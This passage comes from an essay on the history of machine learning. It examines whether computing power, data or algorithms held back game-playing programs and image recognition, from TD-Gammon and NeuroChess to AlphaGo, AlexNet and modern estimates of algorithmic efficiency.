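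Larger networks played better but took much longer to train. The number of games they needed grew roughly in proportion to the number of weights, and so did the time per game, so total training time grew roughly with the square of the number of weights. The smallest network took several hours on an IBM RS/6000 workstation, and the one with 40 hidden units took two weeks. At that rate, 80 hidden units would have taken about eight weeks. Computing power therefore limited these experiments but did not prevent a good result.

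The networks that used only the raw board were about as good as Neurogammon, Tesauro's earlier program, which had won a computer tournament in 1989. To go further, he added Neurogammon's hand-designed inputs, such as the strength of a blockade, and later a search that also considered the opponent's replies. Tesauro (1995), in *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon*, reports the results against leading human players:

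| Version | Self-play games | Search depth | Result against experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 300,000 | 1 ply | Lost by 13 points over 51 games |
| 2.0 | 800,000 | 2 ply | Lost by 7 points over 38 games |
| 2.1 | 1.5 million | 2 ply | Lost by 1 point over 40 games |

TD-Gammon 1.0 had 80 hidden units, according to the encyclopedia article *TD-Gammon*. Forty games are too few to cancel out the luck of the dice, but experts also analysed the moves. Bill Robertie, a former world champion, judged version 2.1 to be within a few hundredths of a point per game of the best humans. Its analysis also changed how people opened the game. For 30 years, almost all experts had played an opening roll of 2-1, 4-1 or 5-1 by moving a checker to an exposed point. TD-Gammon rated a different move higher, and by 1995 nearly everyone had adopted it.

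### Go and chess in the 1990s

Go players take turns placing stones on a grid of 19 × 19 points to surround more territory than their opponent. A player chooses among about 200 moves on average, and the best conventional programs of the early 1990s played barely better than human beginners. Schraudolph, Dayan and Sejnowski (1994), in *Temporal Difference Learning of Position Evaluation in the Game of Go*, first copied Tesauro's approach on a small 9 × 9 board. Their fully connected network, with 40 hidden units, needed 659,000 games to slightly outperform Wally, a weak free program.

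That was more than three times as many games as Tesauro's best 1992 network played. If a 9 × 9 game lasts 80 moves, with 40 candidates to evaluate at each, the training took about 1.4 × 10¹³ FLOP. This is close to the 1.8 × 10¹³ that Epoch AI gives for TD-Gammon, apparently for that 1992 network. Roughly the same method and amount of computation therefore produced a strong intermediate player in backgammon but a very weak one in Go.

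A better network design needed far less training. Schraudolph and his co-authors replaced the plain network with a convolutional one that learned to predict who would own each point at the end, which gave it 81 pieces of information per game instead of one. This network beat Wally after 3,000 games of self-play, about a 220th as many as the plain network needed. A version with fewer than 500 weights, trained against Wally and then against the commercial program The Many Faces of Go, reliably beat The Many Faces of Go set to a low playing level. But it was still weak by human standards, and it handled the opening better than the complicated fighting later in the game.

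NeuroChess, the chess program in Thrun's *Learning To Play the Game of Chess* (1995), relied much more on human knowledge. It used 175 hand-designed features of the board. A separate network was first trained on 120,000 expert games to learn how positions typically develop, and this helped the main network identify which features mattered. NeuroChess won 316 of 2,400 games (13%) against the free program GNU-Chess when both searched two plies ahead. When GNU-Chess searched four plies, NeuroChess won 11 games.

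Thrun's NeuroChess often failed to win endgames even when it had more pieces, and it opened badly. In the expert games, a player who moved the queen to the centre usually did so when it was safe, and usually won. NeuroChess learned that a queen in the centre was good in itself and brought it out within the first three moves. More self-play removed this habit but took far longer, because the program had to search for its own moves.

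KnightCap, the most successful of these programs, used a linear formula rather than a neural network to evaluate positions. The formula added up weighted features of the position, and Baxter, Tridgell and Weaver's late-1990s paper *KnightCap* used temporal-difference learning to set the weights. The program searched many moves ahead, and the learning rule corrected its evaluation of the position at the end of the best line it found. The weights started at sensible values for the pieces and zero for everything else.

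In three days and 308 games, KnightCap's rating rose from 1650, the level of a decent club player, to 2150, the level of a human master. It played people and programs on an internet chess server rather than itself, partly to avoid getting stuck in a narrow style. With an opening book and more features, it later reached 2400 to 2500 on another server. Temporal-difference learning therefore worked in chess on ordinary computers when it had good starting values, varied opponents and a deep search, but this doesn't show that it could have trained a strong neural network for chess.

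### Was it the dice?

Tesauro thought the dice had made backgammon easier to learn. They lead a program into a wide range of positions, while a chess program that plays itself may repeat the same few games and develop a poor strategy that it never learns to beat. They also help ensure that games between random players eventually end. Finally, they make the value of a position smoother, so a small change on the board usually changes the chance of winning only slightly, whereas in chess moving one piece by one square can turn a win into a loss.

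Pollack and Blair (1996), in *Why did TD-Gammon Work?*, went further and removed temporal-difference learning altogether. They gave a network with 20 hidden units and 3,980 weights a much cruder procedure:

1. Add random noise to all the weights to create a challenger.
2. Play the challenger against the current champion, using the same dice for both sides in turn.
3. If the challenger wins clearly, move the champion's weights 5% of the way towards the challenger's.

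At first the challenger had to win three games out of four, then seven out of eight. After 100,000 rounds, the network won 40% of its games against Pubeval, Tesauro's benchmark program, and their best network won 45%. Pollack and Blair concluded that TD-Gammon owed its success mainly to self-play and to backgammon itself, not to its learning rule. They did not think the dice alone were enough to explain it, since adding randomness to other games had generally not helped. One roll can reverse a backgammon game until near its end, which makes it hard for two copies of a program to settle into a pattern of play that suits them both.

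Tesauro (1998), in *Comments on "Co-Evolution in the Successful Learning of Backgammon Strategy"*, replied by testing his 1992 networks against Pubeval:

| Network | Hidden units | Games won against Pubeval |
|---|---|---|
| Hill-climbing (Pollack and Blair) | 20 | 40–45% |
| Temporal-difference learning | 10 | 50.7% |
| Temporal-difference learning | 20 | 55.7% |
| Temporal-difference learning | 40 | 60.2% |

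He estimated that the two networks with 20 hidden units differed by 400 to 550 rating points, as much as an average player and a world-class one. When he repeated the hill-climbing experiment, he found that the weights stayed very small. The units therefore worked only on the nearly straight part of their S-shaped curves, and the network had probably learned no more than a linear formula.

Both the game and the learning rule contributed to TD-Gammon's success. Backgammon is probably unusually forgiving, because random changes would hardly produce a competent player otherwise. Tesauro himself found that a linear formula already plays it better than a typical human beginner. He expected such a formula to be much less useful in chess or Go, where the value of a piece depends more on the pieces around it. The learning rule also made a large difference to how well the program finally played. Dice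 helped but were not necessary, since later programs learned chess, Go and other games without dice by playing themselves.

### Why chess punished slow evaluation

Baxter and colleagues gave another reason, which has more to do with computing power. A backgammon program can play well after looking only one or two plies ahead, because the dice allow so many possibilities that people cannot look much further either. Chess and Othello have tactics that a program can judge reliably only by searching deeply. A deep search evaluates a huge number of positions, so each evaluation has to be fast.

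Thrun found that a large neural network took about 100 times as long to evaluate a chess position as an optimised linear formula. Each position has about 35 legal moves, but the standard search method can skip so many of them that, at best, each extra ply multiplies the search time by only about √35, or six. A program that is 100 times slower therefore searches two to three plies less deeply in the same time. A difference of that size mattered in Thrun's own tests, where giving GNU-Chess two extra plies cut NeuroChess's wins from 316 to 11.

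A faster ordinary computer would not have closed this gap, because it would have sped up the rival program as well. Support vector machines had also gained from faster computers. Neural networks needed either to judge each position much better or to run on hardware that sped up their arithmetic more than it sped up conventional search. Thrun hoped for special neural-network chips, but GPUs and Google's similar processors later provided such hardware.

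Thrun was also short of training time, and he expected excellent play to develop only after far more training than he had time for. NeuroChess had trained on 2,400 games when he published its results, compared with 200,000 for the 1992 backgammon network. But he doubted that more training would be enough, because the hand-designed features left out information about the board and the network could not represent every distinction between positions.

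In 2015 Matthew Lai came close to testing this on modern hardware. His chess program, Giraffe, trained a deep neural network with the method Baxter and colleagues had used for KnightCap. After three days of training, it played at about the level of an International Master, the title below grandmaster. Giraffe also used rectified linear units and a better description of the board, so hardware was not the only change from the 1990s approach. Its performance still suggests that temporal-difference learning had not reached its limit in chess.

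### What Go required

Go programs improved rapidly after 2006, at first without neural networks. Rémi Coulom and others developed Monte Carlo tree search, in which the program plays quick, partly random moves from the current position to the end of the game and records who won. This avoids the problem of evaluating the position directly. The program repeats the process thousands of times and gradually concentrates on the moves that win most often.

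To decide which move to examine next, a common version chooses the one with the highest value of

(wins / n) + c × √(ln N / n)

where n is the number of times it has tried the move, N is the total number of tries, and c controls how adventurous it is. Suppose c is 1 and, after 100 tries, move A has won 42 times out of 70 and move B 15 times out of 30. A scores 0.60 + 0.26 = 0.86, and B scores 0.50 + 0.39 = 0.89. The program therefore tries B next, because it knows less about it.

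The idea of playing out random games was older. Schraudolph and colleagues cite 1993 work by Brügmann, whose program used it to play respectably, though inefficiently, without any knowledge of Go. By Schmidhuber's rule, computation became about 400 times cheaper between 1993 and 2006. The method improves as it plays out more games, so slow computers may well have hidden its value. But the rule for dividing those games among the moves was also new.

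AlphaGo, from the company DeepMind, combined this search with deep convolutional networks. One network identified promising moves and another estimated who was winning. The first learned from 30 million positions in human games and then improved by self-play. The second at first memorised game results, because neighbouring positions in a game are so similar, so DeepMind trained it on 30 million positions from self-play, each taken from a different game. Generating that much data required enough computing power to play all 30 million games.

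In 2017 AlphaGo Zero learned without human games. For each position, its network outputs a probability for each move and an estimate of the game's result. The search uses both to find better probabilities, and training then moves the network's probabilities towards those of the search and its estimate towards the actual result. Each improved network makes the next search stronger. TD-Gammon had only its own next prediction to learn from, whereas AlphaGo Zero could learn from the outcome of a search. DeepMind also found that using a residual network instead of a plain convolutional one raised AlphaGo Zero's rating by about 600 points.

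AlphaZero then applied the same method to chess and beat Stockfish, the leading conventional program, after training on 44 million games. It examined about a thousandth as many positions per second as Stockfish, but its network judged positions well enough to make up for the slower search, which Thrun's network could not do.

Epoch AI's estimates show how much computation separated the early programs from AlphaGo:

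| Program | Year | Training compute (FLOP) | Time at 10 MFLOPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeuroChess | 1995 | 8.6 × 10¹¹ | 1 day |
| TD-Gammon | 1992 | 1.8 × 10¹³ | 21 days |
| AlphaGo, version that played Lee Sedol | 2016 | 1.9 × 10²¹ | 6 million years |

The compute figures for the two early programs are probably too low. TD-Gammon's equals two weeks at 15 MFLOPS, so it seems to describe the 1992 network. Duke University (2021) also gives 1.5 million training games for the later version, over seven times as many as for the 1992 one. Thrun's experiments ran for up to two weeks on up to 20 workstations. If each workstation ran at 10 MFLOPS, together they could have done 2.4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP, which is still only about an eight-millionth of AlphaGo's total.

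### Could better algorithms have closed the gap?

KataGo, a Go program that David Wu published in 2019, shows how much computation the first successful methods wasted. It used the general approach of AlphaZero but surpassed ELF OpenGo, Facebook's version of AlphaZero for Go, with about a fiftieth of the computation, or about 1.4 years of GPU time instead of 74. One of the most useful changes was to have the network predict who would own each point on the board, as Schraudolph and his co-authors had done in 1994.

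A factor of 50 is small next to a gap of 100 million. If each of KataGo's GPUs did about 5 trillion FLOP per second, a third of its peak speed in ordinary arithmetic, training took roughly 2 × 10²⁰ FLOP. A 10-MFLOPS workstation would have needed about 700,000 years for the same training.

KataGo is much stronger than any human, so a program that only matched the best players would have needed less computation. Estimating how much less requires knowing how playing strength depends on computation. Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, measured this by training about 200 AlphaZero networks to play Hex, in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of the board, on boards from 3 × 3 to 9 × 9. Each tenfold increase in training compute added about 500 Elo points. (A lead of 400 points means winning about ten games for every one lost.) Perfect play took seven times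 as much computation for each step up in board size. Neumann and Gros (2022), in *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, found similar regularities in Connect Four and Pentago.

Jones fitted a formula to his results. In the range where networks are better than random but not yet perfect, it is approximately

Elo = 510 × log₁₀(FLOP) − 430 × (board size) − 4,400

where 0 means perfect play. Setting the rating to 0 gives the computation that perfect play requires, and so the time a workstation of the 1990s would have needed with the algorithm of 2017:

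| Board | Training compute (FLOP) | Time at 10 MFLOPS |
|---|---|---|
| 5 × 5 | 7 × 10¹² | 8 days |
| 6 × 6 | 5 × 10¹³ | 8 weeks |
| 7 × 7 | 3 × 10¹⁴ | 13 months |
| 8 × 8 | 2 × 10¹⁵ | 7 years |
| 9 × 9 | 1.6 × 10¹⁶ | 52 years |
| 11 × 11 (extrapolated) | 8 × 10¹⁷ | 2,500 years |

The few dozen workstations that Moravec borrowed over the holidays could have trained a player for 7 × 7 Hex. On a 9 × 9 board, the 1.8 × 10¹³ FLOP that Epoch AI gives for TD-Gammon would produce a player that beats a random opponent only about nine times out of ten. A modern graphics card trained a perfect 9 × 9 player in under three hours. This supports the thesis's prediction that new methods should gain little on old machines, at least for the larger boards. However, Jones used the same algorithm throughout, and a more efficient one might need less compute, as KataGo's did in Go.

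A program can also make up for too little training by searching more when it plays. Jones found that, on the 9 × 9 board, ten times as much training was worth about 15 times as much search. If the relationship holds that far, a laboratory with a hundredth of the training compute would need about 225 times as much search for every move. Deep Blue used nearly all its computing power for search, while TD-Gammon used most of its computing power for training.

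For Go, the most favourable estimate combines KataGo's efficiency with Jones's slope for Hex. If the same slope held for Go, which is only an assumption, a program 1,000 points weaker than KataGo would take a hundredth of the computation, or about 2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. A workstation would still have needed about 7,000 years. ASCI Red, the fastest computer of 1997, could have done the arithmetic in less than a month at its benchmark speed, or in two and a half months at a third of that speed. ASCI Red might therefore have trained a strong Go program, but only if someone had known about residual connections, Monte Carlo tree search and the use of search results as training targets.

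## How much of the 2012 breakthrough came from compute, data and algorithms?

AlexNet won the 2012 ImageNet contest with a top-5 error of 15.3%, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up. Nobody can split that improvement into fixed percentages for computing power, data and algorithms, because the value of each depended on the others. Experimenters can still change one and hold the others constant, and the best experiment of this kind suggests that modern methods would have helped a great deal even on the machines of 1989. The better-known statistical estimates of progress mostly start in 2012, so they provide little evidence about the 1990s.

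### How AlexNet worked

In *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2012), Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton describe a network with 650,000 units. It takes a colour image of 224 × 224 pixels and passes it through five convolutional layers and three fully connected ones. The last layer has one unit for each of the contest's 1,000 categories, and a function called softmax converts their outputs into probabilities that add up to 1. The number of weights and multiplications in each layer follows from the published design:

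| Layer | Filters or units | Positions | Weights (millions) | Multiplications per image (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96 filters, 11 × 11 × 3 | 55 × 55 | 0.03 | 105 |
| 2 | 256 filters, 5 × 5 × 48 | 27 × 27 | 0.31 | 224 |
| 3 | 384 filters, 3 × 3 × 256 | 13 × 13 | 0.89 | 150 |
| 4 | 384 filters, 3 × 3 × 192 | 13 × 13 | 0.66 | 112 |
| 5 | 256 filters, 3 × 3 × 192 | 13 × 13 | 0.44 | 75 |
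| 6 | 4,096 units | – | 37.8 | 38 |
| 7 | 4,096 units | – | 16.8 | 17 |
| 8 | 1,000 units | – | 4.1 | 4 |
| Total | | | 61.0 | 724 |

The convolutional layers do 92% of the arithmetic with 4% of the weights. The zip-code network had a similar but less extreme imbalance.

The network did not fit into the 3 gigabytes of memory on one GPU, so its designers put half of the filters on each of two GPUs, which exchanged results only at certain layers. Each filter in the second layer therefore received only 48 of the first layer's 96 feature maps. Training took five to six days. Krizhevsky and colleagues wrote that the network's size was limited mainly by GPU memory and by how long they were willing to train it, since 1.2 million photographs were enough to train networks too big for one GPU.

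Much of the difference between AlexNet and LeNet-5 is size. According to Dive into Deep Learning's *AlexNet and Learned Image Representations*, AlexNet has eight layers of weights where LeNet has five, and 96 to 384 feature maps per convolutional layer where LeNet has 6 and 16. Its two hidden fully connected layers have 4,096 units each, compared with 120 and 84. It has about a thousand times as many weights as LeNet-5, but its training set was only about 20 times as large as MNIST.

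Labels were still scarce. A label for one of 1,000 categories carries about 10 bits, so 1.2 million labels supply about 12 million bits for 60 million weights. To limit overfitting, the designers used dropout in the first two fully connected layers and altered the training images. They cut a random 224 × 224 patch from each 256 × 256 photograph and sometimes mirrored it, which gives 2,048 versions of every image (32 × 32 × 2). They also varied the colours at random to imitate changes in lighting.

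The winning error rate of 15.3% came from averaging the predictions of seven networks. Two of them had first trained on all 15 million ImageNet pictures. The other five, trained only on the contest's 1.2 million photographs, together had an error of 16.4%, and a single network had 18.2%. The runner-up, which combined several classifiers that used hand-designed image features, had an error of 26.2%. Every team had the same contest photographs, so the supply of labels cannot explain the gap between 26.2% and 16.4%, and a better method or more computation must account for it.

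### Removing one part at a time

An ablation removes one component of a system to measure what it contributed. Krizhevsky and colleagues reported how much four components of AlexNet reduced the error, in percentage points:

| Component | Top-1 error | Top-5 error |
|---|---|---|
| Second GPU, with twice as many filters in most convolutional layers | 1.7 | 1.2 |
| Response normalisation | 1.4 | 1.2 |
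| Random changes of colour | Over 1 | Not given |
| Overlapping pooling | 0.4 | 0.3 |

Response normalisation reduces a unit's output when units at the same position in neighbouring feature maps are very active. If a is the output and S is the sum of the squared outputs at that position in five neighbouring maps, including the unit's own, the new output is a / (2 + 0.0001 × S)^0.75. Overlapping pooling keeps the largest value in each 3 × 3 block but moves only two units at a time, so neighbouring blocks overlap by one row or column.

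The three top-5 figures add up to 2.7 points, about a quarter of the winner's lead over the runner-up. Krizhevsky and colleagues gave no such figure for the components they considered most important. They ranked rectified linear units first among the design's features, because a smaller network had learned six times as fast with them as with tanh. If the same ratio held for AlexNet, training it with tanh would have taken about a month. They wrote that they could not have experimented with networks of this size using the older units. The network overfitted badly without dropout, and they would have had to use a much smaller network without the random patches.

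These components do not fit neatly into the three categories. Rectified linear units are an algorithmic change, but they helped mainly by reducing the computation needed for training. Dropout used extra computation to compensate for the shortage of labeled images, roughly doubling the number of training steps. The random patches also compensated for this shortage, but they added almost no training time because an ordinary processor prepared the next images while the GPUs trained on the previous ones.

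Krizhevsky and colleagues believed their results would improve "simply by waiting for faster GPUs and bigger datasets". Error rates in the ImageNet contest did keep falling, but waiting for hardware was not enough, because some of the improvement came from residual connections and other new methods.

### Modern methods on the network of 1989

In 2022 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy rebuilt the zip-code network and then improved it step by step. He believed the original digits were lost, so he shrank MNIST digits to 16 × 16 pixels and drew 7,291 for training and 2,007 for testing. He also had to guess some details of the connections and starting weights. His copy was close but not exact, misreading 4.09% of the test digits where the original misread 5.0%. Training took 90 seconds on a laptop instead of the original's three days.

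Karpathy left the size of the network and the number of training digits unchanged and added modern methods one after another:

| Change, added to those above it | Passes through the data | Test error |
|---|---|---|
| None (methods of 1989) | 23 | 4.09% |
| Cross-entropy instead of squared error | 23 | 4.38% |
| AdamW, which adjusts the step size for each weight | 23 | 3.59% |
| Random shifts of up to one pixel | 60 | 2.19% |
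| Dropout and rectified linear units | 80 | 1.59% |

The modern methods removed about 60% of the errors. Most of the improvement came from the last two steps, which added shifted images and dropout to reduce overfitting. With cross-entropy, the network learned every training digit perfectly but misclassified about six more test digits, only a slight difference. Rectified linear units made no substantial difference when they were the only change Karpathy made to the original network. Their benefit in AlexNet was faster training, which a network this small hardly needed.

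Karpathy estimates that training for 80 passes instead of 23 would have taken almost 12 days on the 1989 workstation. The Bell Laboratories group could have waited that long. This is the clearest evidence for McCarthy's view, since the group could have achieved a much better result on its own machine with methods that were mostly simple to program. The main qualification is that Karpathy already knew which methods to try. He also measured his progress on the same 2,007 test digits throughout, which may make the final figure look slightly better than it should.

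In the same experiment, Karpathy found that extra passes through the same digits, without new methods, did not substantially improve the original network. He never made the network larger, so this check does not test everything a faster machine could have done.

He then tried more data. With 50,000 training digits, about seven times as many, the 1989 methods had an error of 2.74%. Adding the modern methods reduced it to 1.25%. The first result also needed more computing power. The network made 100 passes through the 50,000 digits, processing 30 times as many examples as the original, and this would have taken about three months on the old workstation.

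After these changes Karpathy was running out of easy improvements. He concluded that further large gains would require a larger network, so in 1989 he would eventually have got stuck without a bigger computer. This is an expert's judgement that he did not test. Modern methods and more data had already cut the error to 1.25%, so digit recognition left little room to show what a larger network could add.

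### Why the credit has no fixed shares

Karpathy's results show how hard it is to divide the credit even when all the combinations are known:

| | 7,291 digits | 50,000 digits |
|---|---|---|
| Methods of 1989 | 4.09% | 2.74% |
| Modern methods | 1.59% | 1.25% |

The total improvement is 2.84 percentage points. If the modern methods are added first, they account for 2.50 points and the extra data accounts for the remaining 0.34, or 12% of the improvement. If the data is added first, it accounts for 1.35 points, or 48%. Each change accounts for more when it is made first because their effects partly overlap. More digits reduce overfitting, as do dropout and shifted images.

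When causes multiply, the last one to arrive gets most of the credit. Suppose a network can learn to recognise 10 kinds of object, and that a faster computer and a better method would each multiply this number by ten. Either one alone brings it to 100, and both together bring it to 1,000:

| Order | Gain from the first change | Gain from the second change |
|---|---|---|
| Computer, then method | 90 (9%) | 900 (91%) |
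| Method, then computer | 90 (9%) | 900 (91%) |

An observer would credit 91% of the progress to hardware if the computer arrived last, or to algorithms if the method arrived last. Removing either one from the finished system would lose 900 of the 990 kinds of object it had gained the ability to recognise.

One solution is to average over all possible orders, which gives each factor its Shapley value, a measure from game theory. In the invented example, each factor then gets 50%. In Karpathy's experiment, methods get 70% and data gets 30%. This treats the factors evenly, but the average does not match any order in which events actually happened. It also does not show whether a factor was necessary, which is what the weak form of the compute-bottleneck thesis claims about faster machines. In the invented example, the computer was necessary even though its share is only half.

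Another solution is to count factors of ten instead of kinds of object. The computer and the method then contribute one factor of ten each, whichever is added first. But this works only if the computer multiplies the number of kinds by the same amount with either method.

### Reaching AlexNet's accuracy with less computation

Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, held the result fixed instead of dividing the credit. They trained newer networks on the same ImageNet photographs until each matched AlexNet's top-5 accuracy, which was 79.1% in their version, and counted the arithmetic operations this took. The number fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019, halving about every 16 months. Moore's law would have given an 11-fold improvement in hardware over the same period.

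The saving came partly from fewer passes through the photographs and partly from less arithmetic per pass. GoogLeNet needed one eleventh as many passes as AlexNet, but each pass took 2.6 times as much arithmetic, so the total fell by a factor of 4.3. EfficientNet-b0, the most efficient network in the comparison, needed 1/22 as many passes as AlexNet and half as much arithmetic in each.

The 44-fold gain depends on details of training. AlexNet had almost reached its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes through the training data, and Hernandez and Brown calculated that stopping there would have reduced the gain to 30-fold. When they lowered the step size gradually instead of in sudden drops, the measured efficiency of newer networks often rose two- to fourfold.

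Their figure gives a rough idea of what the methods of 2019 could have done on older machines. A 44-fold saving would cut AlexNet's training time on a 10-MFLOPS workstation from 1,500 years to 34, or to about 14 months on thirty workstations if communication between them took no time. That would have been a remarkable project in the 1990s, but perhaps possible for a laboratory with a million labelled photographs. However, EfficientNet's structure came from an automated search, which requires far more computation than training one small network.

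The 44-fold gain leaves out AlexNet's own advance over earlier systems. No earlier program had reached AlexNet's accuracy, so Hernandez and Brown had nothing to compare it with. They suspected that such advances are larger than the ones they could measure, and suggested that a new capability might represent a 100-fold gain in efficiency or more. For example, they guessed that scaling up an early program that learned to play video games until it could play Go like AlphaGo might take 1,000 times as much computation or more. These are guesses, but they concern the years between LeNet-5 and AlexNet, which matter most here.

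### Statistical estimates

Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, fitted a formula to published results on ImageNet from AlexNet onwards, without retraining any networks. In the formula, accuracy rises with the amount of computation, the number of training images and the year of publication. The year stands in for algorithms, so anything that made later networks more accurate for the same computation and data counts as algorithmic progress.

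They then compared networks in pairs and used Shapley values to divide up the improvement from one to the other. ResNet-50 is a residual network with 50 layers, BiT-L is a much larger one trained on many more images, and ViT-e is a very large transformer for images.

| Improvement | Algorithms | Computation | Data |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet to ResNet-50 | 65% | 35% | No increase |
| AlexNet to BiT-L | 41% | 47% | 12% |
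| AlexNet to ViT-e | 42% | 44% | 15% |
| ResNet-50 to BiT-L | 31% | 47% | 22% |

Algorithms contributed most in the first years after AlexNet, when researchers were still working out how to train deep networks, and compute and data contributed more later. These shares depend on where the comparison begins and ends, so they do not give a general ratio that applies to the years before 2012.

Erdil and Besiroglu also estimated that better algorithms halved the computation needed for a given accuracy every nine months, with a 95% confidence interval from 4 to 25 months. This is faster progress than Hernandez and Brown found, partly because Hernandez and Brown used AlexNet's accuracy as their target, which is easy to reach. In Erdil and Besiroglu's formula, the halving time is 7.7 months for an accuracy of 60% but only 0.67 months for 88%. An old method might need almost unlimited computation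 to reach a difficult target, which makes the newer method look far more efficient. Choosing a harder target therefore gives algorithms more of the credit relative to hardware.

For language models, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, used a similar approach on about 230 networks from 2012 to 2023. They started from a formula for the error L in predicting the next word:

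L = A / N^α + B / D^β

Here N is the number of weights, D is the amount of training text, and A, B, α and β are constants. Larger networks reduce the first term and more text reduces the second. The formula accounts for better algorithms by letting the effective values of N and D grow by a fixed percentage every year, even if the actual values stay the same. By this estimate, the computation needed to reach a given error halved about every eight months, with an uncertainty range of 5 to 14 months.

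If this rate applied from 2014 to 2023, better algorithms were worth about a 22,000-fold increase in computation. Actual computation grew about a million-fold in those years, which is 58% of the combined growth when counted in factors of ten. The share depends on the method, and with Shapley values, larger networks and training sets account for 60% to 95% of the improvement in performance.

Ho and colleagues warn against taking the 22,000-fold figure literally, because they observed no gain that large in their data. Networks also tended to get more computation and better algorithms together, so the two effects are hard to separate. The formula also could not separate the effect of a better algorithm from that of cleaner training text.

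Later estimates have not settled the rate. *The Closing Window* (2026) cites annual reductions in required computation that range from threefold to sixtyfold. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) checks its fitted rate more directly by looking for individual models that matched the abilities of earlier ones with less computation, but this check relies on fewer models.

### Gains that appear only at large scale

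All three estimates of halving times assume that an algorithm multiplies the value of computation by a fixed amount. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested this assumption by removing innovations from small transformers and measuring how much more computation the networks then needed. Most innovations reduced the computation needed by less than a factor of two. The separate gains multiplied to a factor of 21.7 over an LSTM, but the combined changes gave only 7.9, apparently because several of the innovations solved the same problems.

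When they trained LSTMs and transformers of several sizes, by contrast, they found that the transformer's advantage grew with scale. A transformer needed 7.9 times less computation than an LSTM to reach a fairly high error, and 29 times less to reach a lower one, because its error fell faster with each increase in computation.

How much more efficient a new algorithm is can depend on the error it has to reach. Suppose the error of an old method falls as C^(−1/4), where C is the amount of computation, and the error of a new one falls as C^(−1/3). To reach an error of 0.1, the old method needs 10,000 units of computation and the new one 1,000, so the new method is ten times as efficient. To reach 0.01, they need 100 million and 1 million units, so it is 100 times as efficient. If more powerful computers made the lower error attainable, a historian might record a tenfold advance in algorithms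 even though the new method had not changed.

Gundlach and colleagues extended their curves to the amount of computation that leading models used in 2023 and estimated a total gain of 3,360-fold:

| Source of the gain | Factor |
|---|---|
| Replacing LSTMs with transformers | 352 |
| Balancing network size and training text better | 3.7 |
| Other changes, whose value does not depend on scale | 2.6 |

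The first two gains depend on scale and together make up 88% of the total, counted in factors of ten. The extrapolation is long, because the largest transformer in these experiments had only 29 million weights. A small error in the slope of the LSTM curve would change the result considerably, and researchers have put far less effort into tuning large LSTMs than large transformers.

Even the measured speed of progress depends on the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues considered a series of ever larger transformers with a mixture-of-experts design, which uses only some of the weights for each word. The efficiency of these models relative to LSTMs rises by about 63% a year, but they are always about twice as efficient as ordinary transformers.

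A 10-MFLOPS workstation would have taken 32 years to perform 10¹⁶ FLOP. At that scale, Gundlach and colleagues estimate that algorithmic progress over roughly a decade was perhaps 20-fold, less than the 32-fold improvement they attribute to Moore's law. Most of the language-modelling advances since 2012 would therefore have helped a 1990s researcher only modestly, as the compute-bottleneck thesis predicts for new methods on old machines.

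Karpathy's experiment seems to contradict this, because modern methods removed most of the errors of a tiny network. The amount of data probably explains the difference. His network trained on only 7,291 digits and gained most from techniques against overfitting. The small language models trained on large amounts of web text and hardly overfitted, so Gundlach and colleagues switched dropout off in their LSTMs and got better results. A method that helps a lot when examples are scarce can therefore be useless when they are plentiful. Karpathy also saw the effect of scale when he shrank an image transformer to about the size of the 1989 network and could not match the convolutional network's accuracy.

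Gains that depend on scale are also hard to discover on a small machine. Gundlach and colleagues point out that a method might do worse than its rivals in small experiments but better in large ones. A laboratory that tested such a method on a workstation would have good reason to abandon it. In that case the algorithm is missing because there was too little computing power, and a calculation that assigns compute and algorithms separate shares of the progress hides this dependence.

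### Exchanging old and new machines

A more direct test is to run new programs on old computers and old programs on new ones. Ho and colleagues describe such a test by Johannes Fichte, Markus Hecher and Stefan Szeider, who used SAT solvers, programs that search for a way to make a logical formula true. Solvers from 2019 on hardware from 1999 solved about as many problems as solvers from the early 2000s on hardware from 2019, so hardware and software had contributed about equally. For chess programs, Erdil and Besiroglu cite an analysis by Tom Adamczewski that found hardware about twice as important as software. That result is consistent with Moravec's use of chess as his main example.

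For neural networks, Karpathy's rerun comes close to one half of this test, because he used modern methods with an amount of computation that was feasible in 1989. The Swiss group's plain networks of 2010 come close to the other half, but both experiments used digits. To complete the test for photographs, someone would have to enlarge a network like LeNet-5, with tanh units and no dropout, as far as 2012 hardware allowed and train it on ImageNet.

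AlexNet's ablations give some idea of what would happen. Learning six times more slowly would matter little next to the millionfold growth in computing power since the 1980s. Overfitting would be a bigger problem, although researchers in the 1990s already knew how to shift and distort their images and could have used a smaller network. A single AlexNet had an error of 17.0% on the 2010 contest's photographs, and the best rival methods in 2012 had errors of about 26%. An error close to 17% for the enlarged older network would support the strong form of the thesis for photographs, while an error near 26% would count heavily against it.
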